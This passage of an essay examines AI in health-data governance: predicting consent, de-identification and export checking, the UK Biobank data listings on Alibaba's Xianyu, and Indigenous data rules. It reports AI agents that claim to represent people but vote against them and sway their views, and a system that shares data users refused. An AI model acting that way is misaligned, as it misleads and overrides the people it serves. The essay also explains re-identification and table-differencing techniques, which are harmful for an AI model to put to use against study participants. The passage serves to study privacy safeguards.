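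If the melanoma dataset attracted 50 requests a year and every patient received 50 messages, many would probably stop reading them. The repository's default would then decide most cases, even if its website offered other choices. In a small British study, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) asked 12 participants about later uses of AI agents built from their personal details. Most wanted to give general consent, hear about specific uses and be able to opt out. Patients might prefer this too, and a research repository could offer it, asking them directly only about new kinds of use.

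### Predicting what someone would allow

Another way to ask people fewer questions is to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, did this for everyday AI assistants, which may need a user's passport number to book a flight or bank details to file a tax return. The team asked 205 people about sharing data in such situations. For each item, they could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no with "ask me next time".

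The prediction system combines two methods. In the first, a language model takes a description of the user, including age group, education and attitudes to privacy, along with the user's past decisions and what each one was about. It predicts the user's answer to a new request and gives a confidence level for the prediction.

The second method, collaborative filtering, is also used to recommend films. It learns a list of numbers for each user and for each type of request, so that users who made similar choices have similar lists. To score a new request, it multiplies the matching numbers in the user's list and the request type's list, then adds the results. It predicts "share" if the score is above a chosen threshold. The language model receives the most reliable of these predictions as extra evidence.

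For example, a melanoma patient might have shared their data with two university studies but refused a company's. The AI system would use these choices, and those of similar patients, to predict whether the patient would share their data with a university study that has company funding.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, and it predicted 85.1% correctly. It shared 15.2% of the data that users had refused to share, and withheld 14.8% of the data they had agreed to share. Users had agreed to share in 69.3% of these decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right that often, but it would have overridden every refusal. When the system had none of a user's past decisions, its accuracy was only 66.9%.

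If the same rates applied to the 3,000 melanoma patients, about 920 would refuse a given request, and the system would release the data of about 140 of them. It would also withhold the data of about 310 patients who would have agreed. Wrongly withholding data is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, so a repository would want a stricter threshold for sharing.

Restricting the system to its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions, so users would still have to make the rest themselves. Accuracy also varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth the system predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For requests involving payment details, accuracy was 59.1%. The system would be least reliable for people with unusual or changeable views, who may have the most reason to want a say.

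Even a correct prediction can repeat a user's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that an assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A system that learns from past choices may learn to overshare in the same way. The test included no research data, for which a system would have far fewer past choices to learn from.

### Agents that people help to design

People could correct these errors by helping to build their own agents. Fell's 12 participants helped build agents for decisions about home energy. Each filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of the person. In an interview, participants corrected the description, compared their agent's answers with their own in three situations, and revised the description where the answers differed. They and their agents then responded separately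 to a new set of situations.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. In the separate responses, however, some agents took the same side as their owners throughout, while others disagreed with them on almost everything. The agents matched people best on questions where most participants agreed with each other. They never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on a proposal to slow electric car charging during shortages of renewable power, the agent was in favour and the owner against.

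Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched their agents improve in the interview but had not seen how the agents did on the new questions. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, so the agent's influence accounted for part of the match between them. One participant opposed a proposal because a family with a sick child might be left without heating. Their agent supported it, subject to "strong transparency and safeguards". An owner could read that polite qualification as their own view and miss that the agent had voted the other way.

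Twelve people and one model are too few to estimate how common this is. Some of the disagreements may also reflect people's unsettled opinions on an unfamiliar subject. But most patients have probably thought even less about the reuse of genomic data than about their heating, so the same problem could easily arise there. Fell's participants were sensibly cautious. At first they wanted the agents to give advice and to act only with their explicit permission.

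### Is a correct prediction the same as consent?

Even if a model correctly predicted every melanoma patient's answer, none of them would have given consent. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows a car without asking has taken it without permission, even if the owner would have said yes. If prediction were enough, researchers could enrol people in the original study without telling them, as long as their agreement was predictable. Asking also lets people learn about the project and refuse for reasons their past choices don't reveal.

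The answers that Wu and colleagues left out of their accuracy test illustrate the difference. On average, participants chose "always share" for 34% of requests and "never share" for 11%. For more than half, they wanted the assistant to ask again. If someone answered "yes, but ask me next time", a system that correctly predicts another yes and shares the data has still ignored their request to be asked.

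Broad consent may seem to undermine this argument, because it already leaves later decisions to a data access committee. A model trained on a patient's choices might predict that patient's wishes better than the committee does, so accepting the committee and rejecting the model can seem arbitrary.

But the committee's authority comes from the patients' consent, not from how well it predicts their wishes, so its approval can be valid even if a particular patient would have refused. The model may predict those wishes better, but the patients gave it no authority. The objection does succeed against the view that every new use needs new consent, because that view also rules out broad consent. The committee could still legitimately use predictions. For example, if a model predicted that 40% of patients would object to a project, the committee could survey some patients before deciding. Replacing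 the committee with the model would change the arrangement patients had accepted, unless the consent form allowed for it.

A person can also authorise an agent in advance, much as people authorise a lawyer to sign for them, which is a good argument against the claim that AI can never give consent on someone's behalf. If a melanoma patient instructs an agent to approve non-profit skin cancer studies and refuse everything else, its approval of such a study carries the patient's authority. The agent applies the patient's rule and doesn't need to predict what the patient would want. If the patient says so, the instruction could even apply after they can no longer answer.

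"Approve whatever you think I would approve" is a riskier instruction. People who give a trusted relative that much freedom usually know the relative's judgement from years of experience. Most of Fell's participants were convinced after seeing their agents handle three situations, with corrections. Before accepting this instruction, a repository should have the patient and the agent separately answer a new set of realistic requests, then show the patient where they disagreed. The agent should then act only on the kinds of request it handled well, and tell the patient in time to object before any data leave the repository. The authorisation should lapse after a fixed period or when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the new model may decide differently.

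Who supplies the agent also matters. Fell's participants were wary of agents from energy companies, and patients have similar reason to distrust an agent from a company that wants their data. The repository also has an interest in sharing the data, so an independent body should run the test.

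## Can automated checks protect participants' privacy?

Researchers usually promise not to reveal the identities of people who agree to share their data. Repositories try to keep that promise by removing identifying details before releasing the data, and some also check the results that researchers take out of a secure research environment. Software can do much of this work, but neither software nor a person can tell from a file alone whether a record identifies someone, because that also depends on what the reader already knows.

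### How ordinary facts single out one record

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, so their birth dates span about 34 years, or roughly 400 months. Suppose a neighbour of one participant knows her sex, her month and year of birth, and when she had a hip replacement. If one participant in 20 has had that operation, and the operations are spread evenly over 15 years, the search goes like this:

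| What the neighbour knows | Records that fit |
|---|---|
| Only that she took part | 500,000 |
| Her sex and her month and year of birth | About 600 |
| That she had a hip replacement | About 30 |
| The year of the operation | About 2 |
| The month of the operation | Usually only hers |

None of these facts is secret, and no single one would identify her. But the neighbour needs to know that she took part, because otherwise the matching record could belong to a stranger with a similar history.

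A Guardian reporter tried something like this with real data. According to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, the reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. Such records can include psychiatric diagnoses, HIV test results and drug use.

UK Biobank (2026) replies in its oversight committee's report that this volunteer cooperated, and that it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant without the participant's help. The reporter got the facts because the volunteer cooperated, but a relative or former spouse would already know them. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, since someone who looked up a neighbour in a downloaded file would have little reason to report it.

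Besides deleting names, UK Biobank withholds exact birth dates, rare occupations and the hospital that admitted a participant, and it normally blurs the faces in brain scans. It gives locations only to the nearest square kilometre, or ten kilometres in sparsely populated areas. A project can have the grid square or the census area, but not both, because together they could place a participant's home in the small strip where they overlap.

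A genome is unique to one person (identical twins aside), so rounding cannot make it anonymous. UK Biobank considers the practical risk small, because an attacker would need a second sample of the same person's DNA with a name attached. But the risk depends on what other information about participants is available. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) notes UK Biobank's warning that people could cross-reference the data to identify participants who post about their family trees.

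### Removing names from doctors' notes

A repository can delete a column of names from a table. A doctor's letter is harder to anonymise because it may mention the patient's daughter, employer and village in the middle of a paragraph. UK Biobank avoids the problem by not releasing unedited notes, but researchers then lose any details that the coded records leave out.

A language model can read such letters and replace the identifying details. Developers often report the share of identifiers a tool removes, but as with the consent forms, a tool that scores well on single items can still make errors in many documents. If a tool misses each identifier with probability *m*, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one identifier remains in a document containing *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The miss rates below are illustrative.

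| Share of identifiers missed | Letter with 20 identifiers | Patient file with 100 identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

If the imaginary melanoma study held one such letter for each of its 3,000 patients, a tool that removed 99% of identifiers would leave at least one identifier in about 550 of the letters. Errors probably cluster here too, so fewer letters would contain missed identifiers, but each of those letters would expose more of them.

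The formula also treats all identifiers as equal, although a leftover surname is much worse than a leftover hospital name. A tool that removed every name, date and address could still leave "the lifeboat volunteer who lost a leg", which may describe only one person in the county. A language model is more likely to flag such a phrase than older software that looks for patterns such as phone numbers, but its estimate of how many people fit the description would be a guess.

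A tool can also remove too much. If it deletes every date from the melanoma patients' letters, researchers can't work out how soon the cancer returned. One common solution is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals. A repository choosing a tool should test it on its own letters, count the documents with any identifier left, and ask someone to try to identify the patients.

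### Does AI make re-identification easier?

Matching a record to a person used to require someone to read patiently through social media posts, work out when an operation took place and compare the date with the file. A language model could do this for thousands of people at little cost. The Next Web reports that privacy experts worry about this because many people share fragments of their medical history online.

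The size of the effect on UK Biobank's participants is unknown. UK Biobank's committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification generally. It recommended commissioning outside research together with other health studies. It wanted the analysis to cover current AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and Mythos, rare diseases, and participants' social media habits.

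Even without that research, it is fairly clear that AI adds most risk for people whose birthdays and operations are already online but whom nobody previously had a reason to look up. AI makes searching easier, but it cannot match a record to facts that exist nowhere else, and the neighbour in the hip replacement example hardly needs it. As the tools improve, an old copy on a university computer becomes riskier, so de-identification can weaken even though the file stays the same.

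The committee also shared NIH's worry that a model trained on participants' records could reproduce them. Export checks could miss this risk because a file of model weights doesn't look like a table of patient records.

### When two safe tables expose one person

Results leaving a secure environment are usually safeguarded by a minimum count, so that no table cell describes fewer than, say, ten people. Suppose a researcher in the melanoma study exports two tables about depression among patients at one clinic, and the second leaves out patients who live outside the city.

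| | Depression recorded | No depression recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients at the clinic | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Patients living in the city | 11 | 30 | 41 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both tables pass because every cell is above ten. But subtracting one from the other shows that one patient lives outside the city and has a record of depression. Anyone at the clinic who knows which patient lives outside the city can work out the diagnosis.

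UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and to round counts to a multiple of at least five. Rounding to the nearest five hides the patient here, because 12 and 11 both become 10. But if the true counts were 13 and 12, they would become 15 and 10, and someone who knew the two groups differed by one person could infer that this person had depression. For websites that let visitors browse summary results, UK Biobank sets a much higher minimum of 100 participants per cell.

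A stronger method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each result. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any given output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the repository chooses. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the output reveals very little about whether a particular patient is in the data. For a count, the standard method at this setting adds an error averaging about ten in either direction, which hardly matters for a count of 12,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. The guarantee also weakens with each release. After 50 such counts covering the same people, the factor could be as high as *e*⁵, or about 150.

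Software is better than people at spotting tables that are safe separately but unsafe together. A reviewer looking at the second melanoma table is unlikely to remember the first, especially if another team exported it two years earlier. Ten thousand exported tables form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can compare. The software would also need records of results that researchers exported before the checks began. None of these methods deals with findings that harm a group without identifying anyone in it.

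### What other export checks can catch

Limiting the size of exported files is simple, but file size is a poor guide to risk. A table with the sex, month of birth and one dated diagnosis for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants would be roughly 10 megabytes. The results of a genetic study, with a line of statistics for each of several million variants, can run to hundreds of megabytes yet contain no individual records. A limit low enough to stop the table would also block the genetic results, and a thief could still split the table into smaller files.

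Automated screening can search a file for participant codes, columns copied from the original data, or a table with as many rows as the study has participants. This should catch most careless mistakes, such as leaving raw data in a folder of charts. It is harder to catch someone who renames the columns, removes the codes and mixes the records into a long list of supposed results.

A human reviewer can ask why a file is necessary and whether it fits the project, as the Airlock team at Genomics England does. Reviewers can also notice when each dot on a chart is one patient. But UK Biobank estimated that checking its researchers' exports by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and this workload is its main reason for wanting an automated system.

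### How UK Biobank's data ended up on Alibaba

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. At first, it let them download de-identified data to their own computers under a data use agreement that required them to delete it when the project ended. In 2021 it opened its online Research Analysis Platform to all researchers, and in 2024 it made the platform the normal way to work with the data.

#### Accidental postings

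By then thousands of projects had copies. Journals often require researchers to publish their computer code, and some who posted theirs on GitHub, a code-sharing website, uploaded participants' data with it. According to The Next Web, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove such material. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants. The Guardian reported on the postings in March 2026.

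That same month, medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank's platform seemed to have no checks on outputs, and this turned out to be right.

#### The listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings mentioning UK Biobank or similar studies. Most offered either help with analysis or summary results that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these described data on all 500,000.

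The minister Ian Murray told Parliament on 23 April that the data could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026). The committee describes the exported data as tables, and UK Biobank has never allowed researchers to download whole genome sequences, although The Next Web's headline refers to 500,000 genomes.

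UK Biobank traced the listings through the participant codes, which differ between projects, so even a screenshot could point to its source. All three led to projects that UK Biobank had approved at Chinese hospitals, but the people who took the data were not necessarily approved:

- At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale.
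- At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee, also unregistered, did the same through a registered researcher's account.
- The remaining listing is unexplained. Its screenshot showed codes from a project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital, but the dataset on offer matched a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

The first two accounts come from the hospitals themselves, and UK Biobank could not verify them. It banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals, though it may reconsider the last two bans when its investigation ends.

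#### The gap in the platform

Since August 2024 the platform had marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed their results. Someone could open a table of participant data, alter it slightly, save it as a new file and download it as a "result". UK Biobank trained researchers not to do this, but no person or program checked the files before they were downloaded.

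The company that runs the platform monitored unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. UK Biobank also had tools for finding its data on the internet, but none had flagged the listings, and it might never have found out about them without the email.

#### What the investigation concluded

UK Biobank's committee reported in June that UK Biobank had been too slow to police researchers' use of the data and to contact participants directly, and that managers had taken too long to tell the board. Besides the block on downloads, its nine recommendations include auditing whether researchers have deleted old copies and setting up a security team to look for misuse.

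The committee judged that UK Biobank had contained the incident quickly, because Alibaba removed the listings and apparently nobody had bought the data. This offers limited reassurance, since Xianyu sellers deliver their goods through other channels and UK Biobank's own contractor obtained an extract from one seller. In the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026), one MP asked how UK Biobank could be sure that no further copies existed. UK Biobank can't be sure, because it relies largely on the hospitals' assurances.

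The review was also not fully independent. Three UK Biobank trustees and two outside members of another UK Biobank committee conducted it, with advice from an independent security expert. UK Biobank's general counsel was both the review committee's secretary and one of the executives it interviewed. Even so, the report describes the missing check plainly and includes unflattering details.

The Information Commissioner has asked UK Biobank about the incident and opened a separate inquiry into whether anyone outside UK Biobank committed a crime. The June report gives no outcome for either.

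By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal. An earlier controversy over Chinese researchers' access had led to 166 withdrawals.

### The automated checker

UK Biobank was already planning an automated system before the listings appeared. Its *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, describes software that receives each file a researcher wants to export and a "Decision Engine" that uses AI to examine the file and decide whether it may leave. The engine is mainly meant to find individual participants' data among legitimate results. People would then review only some of the files.

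The promised date has moved several times. In April UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that the system would be in place around the end of 2026. Until then, UK Biobank would limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily. It closed the platform on 23 April to set up these measures and expected to reopen it in early May.

The size limit was not enough, and by June UK Biobank had decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs. It later planned to reopen the platform, at first without any exports. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, Collins (2026) promised a manual check "with only limited capacity" later in the year and an automated one by early 2027. The detailed schedule in the committee's report has the AI component finished later, between April and June 2027.

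As of early December 2026, the automated checker does not appear to be running. On 22 October, Collins announced that an outside security company had confirmed the platform met security requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a 16 December event, describes a staged reopening and says the event will explain what researchers can take off the platform.

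UK Biobank has not published error rates for the system. The most useful one would be how often the system misses participants' records that someone has deliberately disguised, because the committee believes the people involved in all three cases altered the data before exporting it. Testing the system only on accidental leaks would overstate how well it works.

Even with a manual or automated check in place, a determined person could still photograph a screen or hide records in a model's weights, so the claim in the committee's report that such an incident "should no longer be possible" is too strong. More importantly, many older copies remain. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies, even though their agreements have expired. Another 200 or so have exemptions from the 2024 restriction, mostly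 until the end of 2026.

### Why approval is not enough

UK Biobank had reviewed and approved all the projects behind the listings. A program like DUOS would probably have approved them too, since nothing suggests that their stated purposes broke the rules. Better matching of requests to consent would have made no difference. Stricter vetting of the named researchers would not have helped either, because in at least two cases the person who took the data was not one of them.

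Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the incident to argue that oversight should complement the initial review by continuing for as long as researchers have the data, and that institutions should answer for what is found in the logs. This is the right conclusion, though much depends on who does the checking. UK Biobank already required each institution to confirm in an annual report that everyone with access was registered, but an institution that doesn't know its staff share passwords will confirm this in good faith.

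AI could help with monitoring that nobody can do by hand. It could look for logins that are unusual for a researcher, compare exports with the approved project, and search public websites for participants' codes. It would probably struggle to detect two colleagues sharing an account on the same office computer, because their activity could look like one person's. People also have to act on alerts quickly. An alert that someone reads three weeks after an export helps to identify the culprit, but by then the data may have been copied many times.

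Banning institutions gives them a reason to watch their own staff, but it can be unfair to researchers who did nothing wrong. UK Biobank is closing every project at the Second Xiangya Hospital because of one postgraduate. An anonymous researcher, not software, exposed the sale, so a repository that relies more on automated monitoring should still make it easy and safe for people to report misuse. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out the government's expectations for access to genomic data.

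### The cost to legitimate research

More than 28,000 researchers received the email announcing the closure, and almost all had nothing to do with the listings. The platform stopped their analyses midway. Some wrote to UK Biobank about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded projects now at risk. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months but stopped taking new applications until at least late 2026. It also postponed new data releases until the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

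These delays could also harm patients if they hold up findings about disease. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that treating every researcher as a risk would "throttle the science", but thought the committee's report struck the right balance.

Most of the disruption in 2026 came from UK Biobank closing its platform, which it did because it had no export checks. It had opened the platform to all researchers in September 2021 but only began specifying an automated checker in March 2025. The long closure therefore supports building checks early more than it supports doing without them.

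Export checks do have lasting drawbacks, however. A researcher may need to export a chart ten times while revising a paper, and a two-day wait each time adds up to almost three weeks. Research on rare diseases often depends on small counts, so strict minimums affect those patients most. Some brain imaging researchers objected to the move to the platform in 2024 because it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank had to grant exemptions that left more copies of the data in circulation.

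An automated checker could shorten the wait by releasing ordinary summary tables within minutes and sending trained models, unusual file types and very small counts to a person for review. Researchers would also need a quick way to challenge a refusal, because a program strict enough to catch disguised records will sometimes block legitimate results.

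## Can AI apply the rules of Indigenous peoples and other communities?

Removing names and checking exports protect individuals, but a study can still harm a group when none of its members can be identified. If researchers report that a named people has a high rate of schizophrenia, its members may face stigma whether or not they took part. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that the US exemption for research on de-identified data generally applies even when the samples are still labelled with the group's name. An ethics board may therefore never consider this harm.

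Individual consent leaves a similar gap. When some members of a small nation give blood for research, the results also describe members whom nobody asked. The nation may have its own rules about research too, which a university's consent form is unlikely to include.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the Tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested in topics other than diabetes, but he did not rule them out. Markow almost immediately applied for a grant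 to study schizophrenia among the Havasupai, and received it.

The tribal council authorised research on a genetic link to diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. The consent form was much broader and allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". But *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that members who signed it believed the research would be only about diabetes.

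According to the court, researchers took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992. Markow soon reported that there was too little genetic variation among the members to conclude that their genes explained the diabetes. But researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples in at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of this work dealt with schizophrenia or inbreeding, and some with ancient migration from Asia to North America, which contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

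The Tribe found out in March 2003. Carletta Tilousi, a Tribe member, attended a student's defence of a dissertation based on the samples. She asked how the donors had given permission and got an evasive answer. A few days later Martin, who had thought the project was long over, alerted the tribal council. In May the Tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

The Tribe and 52 of its members sued separately. A trial court dismissed both cases, mainly because the letters announcing the claims did not justify the sums demanded, but the appeals court revived them in 2008. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university agreed in April 2010 to pay $700,000 to 41 members. The settlement also included an apology, the return of the blood samples, and joint projects such as seeking money for a clinic and a high school, according to a joint statement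 by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010).

No court decided whether the consent form covered the later studies. The 2008 opinion did not settle the facts either, because at that stage the judges had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour.

### What better reading would have caught

A tool could have compared each later study with two documents, the consent form and the council's authorisation.

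| Later study | Consent form | Council's authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Fits | Does not fit |
| Inbreeding | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Ancient migration | Does not fit | Does not fit |

A program that checked only the consent form would have stopped the migration research, especially if the program used DUO's code for ancestry research. It would have approved the schizophrenia research. A language model with both documents could have pointed out the conflict, but someone would still have had to decide whether members could agree to more than their council had.

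An adult who wants to give blood for schizophrenia research has a strong claim to make that choice, and a council's veto would override it. That claim is strongest when someone joins a national study as an individual. It is weaker in the Havasupai case because the researchers recruited members through the Tribe and studied their samples as Havasupai samples. Any finding would also be about the whole Tribe, which had about 650 registered members in 2010.

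A second objection is that a religious belief should not block accurate findings about human history. But when a tribe withholds its members' blood from migration research, researchers can still study migration with other evidence and publish the results.

### CARE and OCAP

The best-known statement of what communities want from those who hold their data is the CARE principles. Participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted them in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a group that works with Arctic communities on their data. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains the four parts, which are easier to understand with the Havasupai case in mind:

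- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data. The Havasupai wanted help with diabetes, and a paper on ancient migration gave them none.
- Authority to control: others must recognise their right to govern the data. The council had authorised one topic, and nobody went back to it about the others.
- Responsibility: researchers must share how they use the data to support the people concerned. The Havasupai learned of the later studies more than ten years after the first blood samples.
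- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, which includes reuse long after the original project.

CARE complements the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Software can check much of FAIR, such as whether a dataset has a permanent identifier, but it cannot tell from a file whether a people will benefit, as CARE requires. CARE also does not specify which body has the authority to control data, so a repository cannot apply it without knowing the community.

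OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which First Nations in Canada developed in 1998, is more specific. All First Nations own the principles collectively, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre has looked after them since 2010, according to its fact sheet (FNIGC, 2022). Ownership means that a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research about the nation. Access means that its people can get data about themselves wherever the data are, and can decide who else can get them. Possession is physical control of the data, which a second fact sheet (also FNIGC, 2022) describes as the way to assert and protect ownership.

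If a repository pastes a First Nation's restricted records into a commercial chatbot to check whether a request complies with the nation's rules, the company running the chatbot gets a copy. The check itself may therefore break the nation's rules on possession. A model running on the nation's own computers would avoid this.

Other peoples start from ideas different from OCAP's. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, describes technologist Amber Craig's view that information is a living *taonga*, or treasure, which people look after rather than own. Software with a field for the data's "owner" fits OCAP better than it fits Craig's view. Mongabay (2026) reports that some Indigenous researchers doubt whether a broad category of "Indigenous values" exists. FNIGC also expects First Nations to apply OCAP according to their own protocols, so training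 a model on the general principles would not teach it any particular nation's rules.

### Attaching a community's rules to data

Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, offers a way to attach such rules to a dataset. A community registers on an online hub, chooses a label and rewrites the template text to fit its own rule. A repository's software can fetch the label from the hub and show it beside the data, as Local Contexts' *API Implementation Guide* explains. Only communities can apply labels, but institutions and researchers can use notices to tell users that a community has an interest in the data, even if it has not yet made a label.

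Some labels record where material comes from. Others, according to Local Contexts' *TK Labels* (TK stands for traditional knowledge), show which uses the community generally accepts, and anyone planning a different use must contact the community directly. Suppose 150 patients in our imaginary melanoma study belong to one Native American nation, which has labelled their records as acceptable for skin cancer research. If a researcher wants the whole dataset to study ancestry, software could release the other patients' records where their consent allows it, and hold back the 150 patients' records until the nation replies.

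This works only if the software can identify the nation's records. Removing tribal affiliation from the data reduces the risk of stigma but also removes the information needed to apply the label. The repository could keep the affiliation in a separate file, hidden from researchers, and use it to process requests. In January 2026 Local Contexts announced the first international standard for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, which should help keep records linked to the nations they came from.

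A label restricts access only when a repository turns it into an access rule. The template in Local Contexts' *TK Secret Sacred*, for example, is a request that users think about whether they should be using the material. Repositories can turn some labels into access rules only in part.

| Label | What software can do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | Show the label and hold requests outside set dates | Whether the season has begun, if it depends on natural conditions |
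| Secret or sacred | Hide the files and hold every request | Who, if anyone, may see them |
| Community use only | Admit people on a list | Who belongs on the list |
| Accepted uses | Compare the request with the uses listed | Any use not listed |

The seasonal label is hard to automate. A calendar may not be enough, because the template in Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* refers to "specific seasonal changes and conditions" as well as a time of year. If a community tells a story only after the first snow, someone has to report that the snow has fallen. It is also unclear whether a computer searching a recording of the story in July counts as hearing it. The community's old rule does not cover this case, and the community may never have considered it.

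A label on a collection may also not apply to the items inside it. In Mukurtu, a platform that communities use to manage their cultural heritage, a collection's label affects only the collection's own page, according to Mukurtu's *Using Labels and Notices*. The items need their own labels. If an item has none, a program that checks only the item might release it despite the label on its collection. Software should never treat a missing label as permission, especially for older data that nobody has reviewed with the community.

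Some communities deliberately leave rules unwritten. A community would have to reveal where a sacred site is to tell a program which map squares to hide. A family may pass on the rules for a ceremony only to those entitled to perform it. Better text recognition does not help with unwritten rules, and pressing a community to write everything down for the software would expose what it wants to protect. The repository can instead use a rule that gives no reason, such as "send every request for these files to the council".

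### What the tests measured

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language models can apply CARE, OCAP or a community's label to a real access request. Several studies from 2026 tested related abilities.

The closest study to this question is *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), which used AI tools to find references to Indigenous knowledge in 417 publicly available documents about the Canadian Arctic. Inuit partners helped define nine areas of knowledge, such as food systems and governance. One tool picked out more than 100,000 names and terms. An expert reviewed a fifth of them and accepted 94.87%. A second tool sorted passages by meaning, and three experts judged that it had put 68 of 105 (65%) in the right category.

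Recognising that a passage mentions Inuit law is much easier than working out what that law allows. The experts also checked only what the tools had found, so the figures do not measure how much the tools missed. Missing things was the main weakness of the model that read Boehringer's consent forms. The reviewers were academics who work closely with Indigenous communities, and review by community members is still to come. The team deliberately left out sacred and undocumented knowledge, where mistakes could do the most damage.

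Models can also answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is that a green hat is a bad gift for a Chinese man, because it implies that his wife is unfaithful. They tested models with direct questions about taboos and with indirect requests, where a taboo applied but wasn't mentioned, such as a request for help choosing a colourful hat for a friend in Beijing. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the direct questions correctly but gave an unacceptable answer to 87% of the indirect requests. The best of the 12 models and variants tested failed 67% of the indirect requests in English.

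These models are fairly old, and most of the taboos are national customs, which are better documented than one community's rules about its data. The test also required models to recall the taboo unprompted. A repository can include the label's text in every request to the model, which should help a lot. The result is more worrying for unlabelled data, where the model would have to identify unprompted that a community might object. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found a similar gap. Models' answers were not consistently more respectful for countries where their knowledge of customs was better.

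Training can narrow the gap, but He and colleagues found that teaching models about taboos also made them wrongly identify taboos where there were none. Adding material on people's values to the training reduced these errors. In a repository, an oversensitive model would reject research that a community wants.

AI performance can also differ sharply between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), AI models and community representatives rated how well AI-made stories fitted five African cultures. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated closely with those of the Luo representatives (0.88, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with those of the amaXhosa representatives (0.28). The representatives agreed with each other about equally well in both communities, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. A repository that tested a model with one community would therefore learn little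 about how the model would perform with another.

### Knowing the rule and having the right to decide

Better models will probably avoid many of these errors. If a model has no information about a nation's restrictions on migration research, a label or a copy of the nation's law can supply it. But these improvements don't give a model the authority to consent.

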